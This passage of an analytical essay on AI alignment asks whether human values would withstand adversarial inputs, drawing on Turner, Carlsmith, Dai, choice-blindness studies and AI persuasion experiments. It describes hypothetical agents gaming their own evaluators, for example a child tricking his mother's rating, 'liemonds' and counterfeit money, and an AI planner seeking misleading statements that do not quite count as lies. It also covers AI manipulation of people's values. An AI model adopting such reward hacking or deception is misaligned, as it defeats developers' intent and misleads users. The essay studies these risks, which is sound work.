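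Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives a bolder version of the human counterexample in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He claims that for any person, however moral, there are inputs that would make them act badly, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion. He doesn't conclude that everyone is unaligned, because he thinks what matters is whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that break its values. People don't want to be tortured into betraying their friends, and they take steps to prevent it.

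Pope's examples, such as torture, don't work by making someone misread a picture as an illusion does, so his version drops the idea that the fault lies only in perception. In his view, even a system whose values would give way under attack can count as aligned, provided it avoids the attack. He thinks that developers will find it far easier to create an AI with this kind of caution than one that no input can corrupt, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 already showed weak signs of it when he wrote. He also observes that attempts to jailbreak ChatGPT come from its users, and that the model does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules.

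Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worked out the reasoning behind this view in 2022. He thinks of a value as an influence on decisions that is present in some situations and absent in others. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for it when hungry or remembering where the shop is. The person would still value candy without one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy". These tendencies don't have to be perfect, because the value isn't a formula that something else is trying to maximise.

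In Turner's main example, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well, and Turner imagines two children she could raise. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well, while evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as such. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child, who chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother, notices her crush on the gym teacher. Plans that put him near the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings, so he spends a little less time working. When he becomes much smarter, he studies how she rates plans and finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, so he does it.

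Value-child is just as clever, and his mother's judgement is just as easy to fool, but he has no reason to use the blackboard trick. He judges plans by whether they involve working hard, and scribbling symbols doesn't. He may also try to prevent his values from drifting, since that would mean less hard work later.

Evaluation-child suffers from an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. If all the available plans are equally good, and each rating is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. The overrating grows slowly when errors are random, but it can be far larger when an agent deliberately looks for errors. Turner accepts that nobody can avoid the curse altogether, but a researcher choosing among three projects, who may reject a good one because she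 was grumpy when she considered it, will survive the mistake.

Turner concludes that an agent's values don't have to withstand every possible input. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching for plans that trick its own judgement will not produce many diamonds, so it doesn't search for such plans. He also imagines an altruistic man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular holiday home with his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency.

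This answers the worry from *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that an agent's own search will find the rare plans that its goal wrongly ranks above all others, but only for agents that aren't trying to maximise the rating itself. The two-stage scheme, in which an agent takes whichever action its goal U ranks highest, describes the kind of agent that Turner thinks developers should not build. His criticism is also about how a trained agent makes decisions, not about the use of ratings during training, so it doesn't address FAR.AI's concern that a main system can learn the wrong goal from a helper that is easy to fool.

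### When the agent's own planning is the attacker

Turner's critics argue that an agent's own planning can act as the attacker. In a common design for game-playing AI, one network predicts what each action will lead to, another proposes actions, and a third, the value function, scores the outcomes. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose outcome scores highest. If the value function gives some bad outcomes very high scores, the search is well suited to finding them, so ordinary planning will trick the agent even if it has no desire to trick itself.

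In an online debate about Turner's view, one critic invented "liemonds", objects that an agent's value function scores as diamonds but that are much easier to make in large quantities. The critic argued that an intelligent agent that wants diamonds will eventually think of liemonds and make them, because its value function gives them a higher total score than any number of diamonds it could realistically make. Training may have blocked one route to liemonds, but new situations open others.

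The critic distinguished two ways in which an agent could go wrong over money. First, it could tamper with its own mind to believe that it had a million dollars. Turner's argument covers this case, because when the agent imagines that future it can see that it won't have the money, and it rejects the plan. Second, it could print a million counterfeit dollars, because training had left it with values that treat counterfeit money as just as good as real money. This agent knows that the notes are counterfeit and is content with them, and only the people who trained it object. Its wish not to be duped therefore gives it no reason to avoid the plan.

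Another participant took Turner's side, arguing that the agent uses its planner as a tool for particular purposes, such as finding a route to a bar or getting a promotion, and doesn't tell it to make the value function's score as high as possible. In this view, an agent that wants diamonds asks how people make diamonds, and the books, experts and experiments it consults will teach it about diamonds. To learn how to make liemonds, it would have to ask different questions, which its training gave it no reason to ask. The more real diamonds it finds, the better it gets at finding them.

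Turner's defender accepted that an agent that searches for the outcome with the highest value score is optimising its value function. The critic accepted that an agent may care about the real world, not just its internal scores. They disagree about which kind of agent developers will end up with as systems become more capable, and the analogy with people can't settle that. People do not rate millions of complete plans and take the best, and they often reject plans that are too strange or extreme. But they also come up with ideas that nothing in their past pointed to. The critic's example was someone who values saving lives and decides to have people's heads frozen so that a computer can one day simulate their minds. Judged by what evolution selected for, that looks like a flaw in the value function, since a simulated person has no genes to pass on.

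The counterfeit case seems the strongest point on either side. Turner shows convincingly that an agent needn't look for its own weak spots. He doesn't show that the agent's values would be close enough to what the developers intended when it was planning in good faith and met a case they hadn't foreseen. Value-child is safe in the story because he really cares about working hard, but the story doesn't explain how his mother gave him that value. She could not have checked it while he was young, since both children behaved alike at first.

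### Recognising a cat and making the most cat-like image

Carlsmith takes up the same point in the eighth essay of his series, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He compares strange motives with strange ways of recognising pictures, rather than a fooled AI with a fooled person. Image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial examples that don't fool people, which suggests that they recognise cats in a somewhat alien way. Yet they label ordinary cat pictures, including unfamiliar ones, reliably enough to be useful. He thinks that AI systems with alien motives may likewise behave well enough in the situations they actually encounter.

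The comparison depends on what an AI's motives have to do. Carlsmith contrasts classifying an unfamiliar picture of a cat with creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for classifying, but making the most cat-like image pushes the concept to its extreme, where small errors matter. He grants that an AI whose goal was to reshape the long-term future would be like the image-maker and would need almost perfectly correct values. Developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, and refusing is more like classifying. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, without searching for the most honest one.

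Carlsmith illustrates how much error this allows by imagining one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second AI might still refuse to lie in every situation that matters. People's ideas of honesty differ too. Suppose Bob and Sally agree about nearly all everyday cases, and you trust Sally in some unusual situation. The difference between their concepts is a reason for some doubt about Bob, but not for assuming that he will lie.

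Carlsmith comes closest to the human case when he asks how anyone could find out what a system's concept of a cat is like at its extreme. One method is to ask an image generator for the most cat-like image, which gives sensible pictures. Another is to use gradients to find the input that a network most confidently labels "cat". Carlsmith leans towards the gradient method, but says it is unclear what it would turn up in people, or how human-like the results would seem to us. The human counterexample assumes that a person who can be fooled still has sound values. If someone could search a human brain's concept of kindness the way attackers search a classifier, the result might be as odd as an adversarial image, and nobody knows whether that would count against the person's motives.

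Carlsmith also considers people in discussing the claim that slightly wrong values lead to disaster when a powerful agent optimises for them. He notes that the usual arguments for this claim would apply to the small differences between one person's values and another's. If we find it implausible that those differences would lead to disaster, we should ask what makes AI different. He answers that AI systems differ psychologically from people far more than people differ from one another.

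Despite his optimism, he says an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier, and he calls relying on alien motives in AI systems smarter than people extremely dangerous. He also concedes that an AI's own planning can put pressure on its refusals, which doesn't happen when a classifier labels a photograph of a cat. If an AI is told to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying, for example, its planner does better by finding profitable statements that mislead people but fall just outside its concept of a lie.

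## The view that human goals can be attacked too

Carlsmith left open what an attacker would find by searching a human brain the way attackers search a classifier. Some writers on AI safety expect that such a search would find inputs that change what a person wants. They think human goals look intact only because nobody has attacked them with comparable tools. Someone attacking a network can try millions of small changes, measure the exact effect of each one, and start each time from an identical copy. Advertisers, cult leaders and con artists have tried for centuries to change what people want, but they have to guess what will work, and their targets remember earlier attempts.

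If these writers are right, the human counterexample has a weak second premise, that a person who misjudges an image keeps the same goals. The premise may hold for adversarial images only because the people who make them are just trying to cause a wrong label.

### Wei Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, set out the argument in 2018. Machine-learning systems go wrong on adversarial inputs and on inputs unlike their training data. People also learned their values from a limited range of experience, and Dai saw no reason to expect those values to hold up better outside it. He had previously thought of people as being like software with a few rare bugs, but he came to think that they behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and badly everywhere around it.

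An AI that sincerely wants to help could push people out of that region by accident. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or create something far more addictive than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what its user would like most is in effect searching for adversarial examples, because the user may rate an option highest due to a flaw in their judgement. The AI might also produce a wrong moral argument that hardly anyone can resist.

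The other problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, their owners will have reason to use them to change other people's values. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job, because an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could refuse all outside messages, but they would then miss anything that might improve their moral views. Someone who is certain that his values are right loses little this way, so Dai expects people with simple, fixed values to have an advantage over people who are still making up their minds. Manipulation also limits Turner's reply that agents avoid inputs that would corrupt them, because people can avoid only what they can recognise.

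One researcher told Dai that the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something seems wrong. The researcher added that adversarial images make networks fail on pictures very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has worked well in settings very different from those of our ancestors. Dai agreed that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples of people overcoming this safeguard in others.

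Those examples are evidence that people can come to support terrible things. They are less clear evidence that people's final goals, the things they want for their own sake, can change, because people in such movements usually also hold many false beliefs. Someone who joins a persecution because he thinks its victims are plotting against his country may want much the same things as before.

The argument also matters for training AI. In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Dai considered making an AI's values robust by asking people during training how good various strange situations are. He called this slow and costly, and also "scary" if human values already have adversarial examples, because the AI would then learn from corrupted answers. He thinks researchers first need to understand how philosophical reasoning works, then use that understanding to find and repair the flaws in human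 values.

### Manipulation tailored to one person

In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest fears about AI in the medium term. He described scrolling through Twitter for two hours and then wondering what he had just done, even though the software only rearranges existing posts. If a program could generate video, audio and text live, tailored to his brain using his history of online interactions, he said, "I wouldn't stand a chance".

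His evidence came from images. People saw two versions of a picture and had to say which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. One version had been altered to make image networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. No pixel value changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. People chose the cat version 2 or 3% more often than chance would predict.

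A bias of that size in a forced choice does not come close to controlling what someone buys or believes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* emphasizes that the perturbations affect machines far more than people. It describes their effect on human perception as concerning but does not test the practical consequences. The experiment measured only what people thought a picture resembled, so it provides no direct evidence about what they want.

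Scrolling is the better example. Sohl-Dickstein presumably wanted to see the next post while he scrolled, and afterwards he wished he had stopped. The software had influenced what he wanted in the moment without changing the lasting goal by which he judged those two hours wasted.

### The argument from uniform cortex

In 2022, researchers reported that small, well-chosen changes to a picture disrupted the responses of single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about as easily as those of units in an adversarially trained network. A commenter in an online discussion of the study extended the result to human goals. The commenter argued that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has much the same structure in the areas that handle language, movement, vision and planning, so a person's concepts of "good" and "ethical" should be about as open to attack as the concepts of "dog" and "snake".

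The discussion then described a hypothetical attack of this kind. The researchers had altered pictures of a dog until certain neurons in a monkey's brain responded as if it were looking at a pressure gauge, though people still see a dog. A superintelligent system might similarly rearrange someone's surroundings to excite the parts of the brain that respond to virtue. Everything would then feel extremely virtuous to that person but not to anyone else, because the attack would exploit the quirks of one brain.

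People in the discussion drew opposite morals from this. One was that robust alignment is so hard that it doesn't work even in humans. The other was that a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's, so the job may be easier than it looks. These morals agree about the facts and differ over whether human robustness is good enough. I would not lean too hard on the reassuring one. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI system, and an input that corrupts one copy should corrupt the rest, whereas an attack fitted to one brain will mostly fail on others. (One participant asked whether people's quirks would average out if the attacker had to sway the typical member of a group of 100.)

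The argument is weakest where it infers similar robustness from similar structure. Adversarial training can make one image network much harder to fool than another with the same design. Training matters at least as much as structure, and people learn "good" very differently from how they learn "dog". Children hear excuses, argue about fairness and meet people who are trying to trick them, which may work as a kind of adversarial training. But they get far less reliable feedback about what is good than about what is a dog, so their concept of "good" could end up either more or less robust than their concept of "dog".

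Viewing time also matters. The pictures appeared for a tenth of a second before a grey mask covered them, and another commenter was willing to bet that a monkey would get them right with a longer look. People usually have more than a tenth of a second to make a moral decision.

The correction test also poses a problem for the analogy. Anyone can correct a person who mistakes a dog for something else by saying "that's a dog", because what the animal is doesn't depend on the viewer's opinion. It is much less clear what fact would correct a person whose surroundings merely feel virtuous.

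### What it would mean for values to be fooled

One of Dai's readers raised this difficulty as an objection. Calling an image adversarial assumes there is a right answer that the system gets wrong. For alignment, a person's own values are the right answer. They may conflict with each other or change over time, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong by their own standard.

The objection applies only to people. Developers meant an AI to have certain goals, so if an attack changes them, the new goals can be judged wrong against what the developers intended. Nobody has a specification like this for a person, so the claim that someone's goals were corrupted is more open to dispute than the same claim about an AI, where its meaning is fairly definite. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about AI goals from the human case, whether for or against their robustness.

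Dai first answered that a person's values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and lead to more or less random judgments outside it. He didn't think those judgments should count as what the person really values. The reader replied that final goals are always arbitrary, since nothing further justifies them, and that he would expect to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai answered that some values still seem more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the person's brain, and he thought random judgments about unfamiliar situations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

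Dai then partly conceded the point. He suggested that values apply to a person's mental model of a situation, and that when the situation is too strange, the model breaks down and the person can't evaluate it. Adversarial examples might then work on the part of the mind that builds the models. He thought many ineffective charities might succeed this way, by exploiting the part of the brain that judges how much good our actions do. But a donor to a useless charity is mistaken about the world. She still wants to help, and would probably give elsewhere if she knew what happened to her money. On this account the human counterexample still holds, because the attack changes the donor's beliefs but not her goal.

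A more promising answer is that a change in someone's values is an attack if the person would reject it after thinking it over, with enough time and full knowledge of how it came about. This works well for two hours of unwanted scrolling, but less well for a convert to a cult, who may endorse her new values however long she thinks. Her earlier self would have rejected them, but that doesn't settle whether the change was an attack, because earlier selves also reject changes that most of us would call growth. For example, a man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion might be horrified to learn that he will one day marry into it.

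Some alignment researchers avoid choosing between earlier and later selves by imagining an idealised version of the person, who can have whatever experiences she believes would improve her judgement. But Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that the idealised person might conclude that she is living in a simulation and change her behaviour accordingly, and Dai pointed out that she might favour her own interests over the real person's. Reflection can also lead people astray without outside help. One commenter told Dai that instinct is the real safeguard, because people can reason their way to a theory that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, while their gut tells them that killing so many is wrong.

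Another commenter argued that the problem is either hopeless or unreal. If nobody can ever identify the cases in which human values go wrong, nobody can fix them, and if people can identify them, their values as a whole never went wrong. But people may identify the error too late. An attack on someone's values only has to last until they make the decision the attacker cares about. A gambler, for example, may recognize his mistake the next morning, after he has lost his house.

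I think the appeal to reflection gives "fooled" a usable meaning for temporary changes, where the person opposed the new want beforehand and disowns it afterwards. It fails for the most thorough attack imaginable, because the victim would sincerely defend the new goal on reflection, even after learning how someone had implanted it. The correction test is more useful for sorting the evidence, since an effect that persists after the person learns the truth is a better candidate for a changed goal than one that disappears.

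### Trained adversaries in simple games

The closest thing to an adversarial attack on human choices is in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). Nobody can run hundreds of thousands of practice games against human volunteers, so the researchers used a neural network as a stand-in, much as people who attack human vision do. They recorded people playing a game normally and trained the network to predict each player's next move. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network by trial and error, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

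In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right, then saw a smiley face if their choice was rewarded or a sad face if it wasn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would be rewarded. It had to give exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game, so neither side was better overall. It still got 157 players to choose its target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. It did this mostly through timing, placing the target's rewards on rounds when the player was likely to choose the target and using up the other side's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to see them.

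Suppose the target is the left side, the game lasts 100 rounds, and a player chooses left 70 times and right 30 times. If the rewards are timed perfectly, the player will have seen left pay 25 times out of 70 and right never pay. On that evidence, a player who wanted smiley faces, which were worth a cent each, would have good reason to prefer left. The player earns 25 cents, the same as someone choosing at random would expect. Only a player who knew the schedule could do better, earning up to 50 cents.

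The adversary misled players about where the rewards were. It depended on them continuing to want those rewards, since a player who stopped caring about smiley faces would have been harder to steer. Telling players the reward schedule would presumably have ended the effect at once, though Dezfouli and colleagues did not test this.

Their second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the ordinary game had made more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. These look like slips by people who were still trying. Boredom may also have played a part, and a bored player arguably cares a little less about getting the answer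 right, but that loss of motivation is small and temporary.

The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds the player received 20 units of money and could send any of it to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return a share. The partner was the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and paid nothing in the last round. If a player sends all 20 units, the partner gets 60, and by returning 75% it leaves the player with 45. A player who then sends 20 again may get nothing back. Against 209 people, this adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random. A confidence trickster works the same way, and the victim keeps coming back because he wants to make money. Another version of the adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method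 can also steer people towards a fair result.

Attacks designed for one kind of learner did poorly on another. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary against Q-learning, a simple formula for learning from rewards, and it steered Q-learning to the target on 73.4% of choices. The adversary built on human data did so on only 55.2%. So an attacker needs a fairly accurate model of how people choose, which is easy to get for a two-button game but would be far harder to get for something like a person's loyalties.

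### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone secretly swaps what they chose for something else, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened. Some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the swapped-in face had.

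Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement said that large-scale government surveillance of email to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each person to read some of the answers aloud and explain them. By then, a strip of paper had come off the page and revealed reversed versions of two statements, so someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to agree with permitting it.

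People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating. Those who believed they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

Of all the experiments here, this comes closest to showing that someone can reverse a person's values in a few seconds. But the experimenters also gave people false evidence about themselves, in the form of a page in their own handwriting. Most people trust such a page, and those who noticed something odd usually thought that they had misread the question. Those who noticed at once mostly changed the rating back to fit their original view, so they passed a kind of correction test. (They also tended to be the people with the strongest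 opinions on the question, so the others might not have done the same.)

Experiments on voting have had mixed results. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey during an election campaign to place them in the opposite camp. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and found no such effect. In their face-to-face version, 56 people detected 53 of 131 altered answers, and none of those who had chosen a candidate switched, although the researchers told them that their answers put them on the other side. Some said that the questions had not touched on their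 real political beliefs. In a much larger online version, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change, so something of the original opinion must have remained. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can even come to like the swapped-in option more, but the findings it cites were measured seconds after the choice.

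I think a survey answer about morality partly reflects a settled value and is partly made up on the spot, and that the trick works on the made-up part. That is less alarming than a reversed goal, but it weakens the human counterexample in another way. The obvious way to check whether fooling people has changed their goals is to ask them before and after, but their answers are a poor measure if they will defend the opposite of what they said minutes earlier.

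### Persuasion by AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, provides the largest body of evidence on manipulation by conversation. In four experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with a human or AI persuader, or with an AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. They were not told whether their partner was human.

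The AI systems moved people by about 13 points compared with the neutral chat. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

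Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage to volume. The AI typically replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. People could also barely tell when a partner was making things up, since the share of false claims was nearly unrelated to their sense that the partner had lied. These results support Dai's point that defenders will struggle to separate manipulation from information.

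The results fit a change of belief better than a change of goal. Suppose someone cares equally about hospital waiting times and taxes, and opposes a tax rise because she expects it to shorten waits by only 1%. If a chatbot convinces her that the figure is 10%, she may support the tax rise without caring any more about hospitals. Ratings of agreement with a policy can't show whether her beliefs changed or how much she cares did. Researchers could tell the two apart by later telling people which claims were false and asking again, or by asking how they would trade shorter waits against higher taxes.

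A change in behaviour doesn't prove that someone's goals have changed either. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so it may simply have convinced people that a small gift would do more good than they had thought. They already had some wish to help children, and only £1 was at stake.

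The effects also faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

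This complicates Dai's claim that an attacker can easily check whether manipulation has worked. An attacker can easily check someone's opinion right after a conversation, but has to wait months to learn which attempts to change lasting values succeeded. An attacker who optimises for quick agreement may end up with agreement that doesn't last. However, these were mostly short conversations between strangers, with a median length of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. Many people now talk to the same AI system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

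## How far images made to fool machines also fool people

The human counterexample relies on the assumption that images built to fool neural networks also make people misjudge what they see. If such images hardly affect people, it matters much less whether human goals survive them. The best-known evidence comes from two sets of experiments, published in 2018 and 2023 by largely the same researchers. In the first, people had a fraction of a second to look and sometimes gave the wrong answer. In the second, they could look for as long as they liked, and the perturbations slightly shifted their choices without changing what they thought the pictures showed.

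### Cat or dog in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues sat 38 people in a dim room, 61 centimetres from a computer screen with a high refresh rate. A cross drew each person's gaze to the middle of the screen before a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten 20-millisecond frames of high-contrast static followed the photograph as a mask, to limit how long the brain could process it. The person then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each person did between 140 and 950 trials.

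The short exposure made small effects easier to detect, because people who can study a photograph of a cat almost never call it a dog. At 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a perturbation can add to them. A short exposure should also make human vision behave more like the networks under attack, in which signals travel only forwards from one layer to the next. The visual cortex has many times more connections running back from later stages to earlier ones than running forwards, but the mask leaves the returning signals little time to have an effect.

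Since the attack had to rely on transfer, the researchers built each perturbation against ten networks at once, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They put a simulated retina in front of each network to blur the picture increasingly towards its edges, much as the eye does when it looks at the centre. Without this blurring, the attack might have depended on fine detail near the border that no eye could make out.

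Elsayed and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 32 on the 0–255 brightness scale, about an eighth of the full range. People could see the perturbation on the screen. The team wanted it large enough to give the attack a good chance, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the right animal. They kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks, then tested them on two more networks that they hadn't used to make the pictures. The attack produced the intended wrong label on 57–89% of the pictures.

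In each session, people sorted cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Every session mixed unaltered ("clean") photographs with perturbed ones. However, people might do worse on the perturbed photographs simply because the perturbation made the pictures harder to see.

The researchers therefore added a third kind of picture, with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the disturbance the same, but the disturbance no longer lines up with the animal. The flipped version changed the answers of the two extra networks on at most 1.5% of pictures. If people do worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, the way the perturbation fits the picture must matter.

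Even that would leave another possible explanation. A perturbation that lines up with a cat's ears might hide them, and with only two buttons, anyone who fails to see a cat may press "dog". To rule this out, the researchers added a condition they called "false". They showed, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session where the only buttons were "cat" and "dog". Both answers are wrong, and hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer either. If people press "dog" more than half the time, the perturbation must be adding something dog-like. The perturbation size in this condition was 40.

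### What the flashed pictures did

In the false condition, people chose the label the attack aimed for more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables. When the researchers sorted these answers by speed, the bias was clear among quick answers but too small to distinguish from chance among slow ones. They suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had made them confident. Slow answers might come from people who had seen almost nothing and were guessing, or from people who had rejected their first impression after more thought, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

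For the ordinary pictures, which each had one correct answer, the researchers counted how many people were less accurate on the perturbed versions. Most people did more than one of the three tasks.

| Task | People tested | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

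For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. If the perturbation made no difference and each person were equally likely to do better or worse, at least 29 would do worse about once in 17,000 tries. The comparison with flipped pictures is the one that counts, and its head count is much less lopsided. There, 22 of 35 people did worse, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 9% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 8% for spiders and snakes and about 1% for vegetables.

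Elsayed and colleagues compared average accuracy over all trials, which uses more of the data than counting participants does. The gap between perturbed and flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables, where chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. It was borderline for spiders and snakes (about once in twenty). That is odd, because spiders and snakes gave the strongest result in the false condition. That pair also had the fewest participants.

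*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports the same 38 people's data again, as its first experiment, and gives the size of the effect. People had a sixteenth of a second to look at each picture, and their error rate, pooled over the three tasks, was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on perturbed pictures than on flipped ones. The effect on the two extra networks was much larger. They got 85–95% of the flipped pictures right and only 6–17% of the perturbed ones.

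People tended to respond more slowly to perturbed pictures than to clean or flipped ones, though only two of the comparisons were statistically clear. In the false condition, the tasks with the strongest bias had the fastest answers. The researchers report a perfect inverse correlation between bias and response time, but it rests on only three tasks. According to the researchers, a cat perturbed towards "dog" contains evidence for both answers, and the conflict slows people down, whereas an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" contains evidence for only one of the two.

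### People with more time

Elsayed and colleagues say that the same pictures do not fool people who have no time limit, but their direct evidence for this is thin. They single out one picture, a spider perturbed towards "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, and 13 participants in an email survey judged it with no time limit. For the other pictures, the researchers invite readers to look for themselves.

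A later check partly contradicts them. The 2023 team gave 50 people recruited online the cat-or-dog task with no time limit, and the participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones. The team suggests that some of the effect, here and in the original experiment, may come from perturbations that cover up the parts of an animal that identify it. Errors caused by that loss of information would be weak evidence about whether people and networks make the same mistakes. This objection does not apply to the false condition, but the team did not repeat that condition without a time limit.

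Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why adversarial images fool people less when they have more time to look. One is that people with enough time are fundamentally more robust, because signals running backwards and sideways in the visual cortex correct the first impression. If so, engineers might build more robust networks by copying those connections. The other is that people remain highly vulnerable however long they look, but attacks built on forward-only networks miss the weaknesses of a brain that works differently.

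The strength of the human counterexample depends on which of these is true. If people with time to look are robust, then outside the laboratory they are rarely fooled in the way a network is. If they are vulnerable to attacks that nobody has yet built, the experiments so far have tested them only against weak attacks, and the effect of stronger ones is unknown. The 2018 experiment can't show which is true. The obvious way to find out is to test people with attacks fitted to measurements of the brain.

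A simpler explanation may also be enough. A longer look provides more evidence that the picture shows a cat, which could outweigh a faint hint of "dog" that is still having an effect. If so, the perturbation affects people even when they have unlimited time, and an experimenter could detect the effect with a task in which recognizing the true object doesn't help anyone answer.

### "Which image looks more cat-like?"

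In the later experiments of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people at home saw two versions of one photograph side by side. The images stayed on screen, with no mask, until the person answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions might show the same omelette, so recognising it did not help in choosing between them.

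The perturbation sizes were 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, or one-sixteenth to half the size Elsayed and colleagues had used. The researchers built the perturbations on six networks and designed them to survive rotation, shrinking and shifting, because they couldn't control participants' screens or viewing distance. Each person answered 104 questions, eight of which had an obvious answer, and the program ended the session for people who failed those. The three experiments had about 390 participants each.

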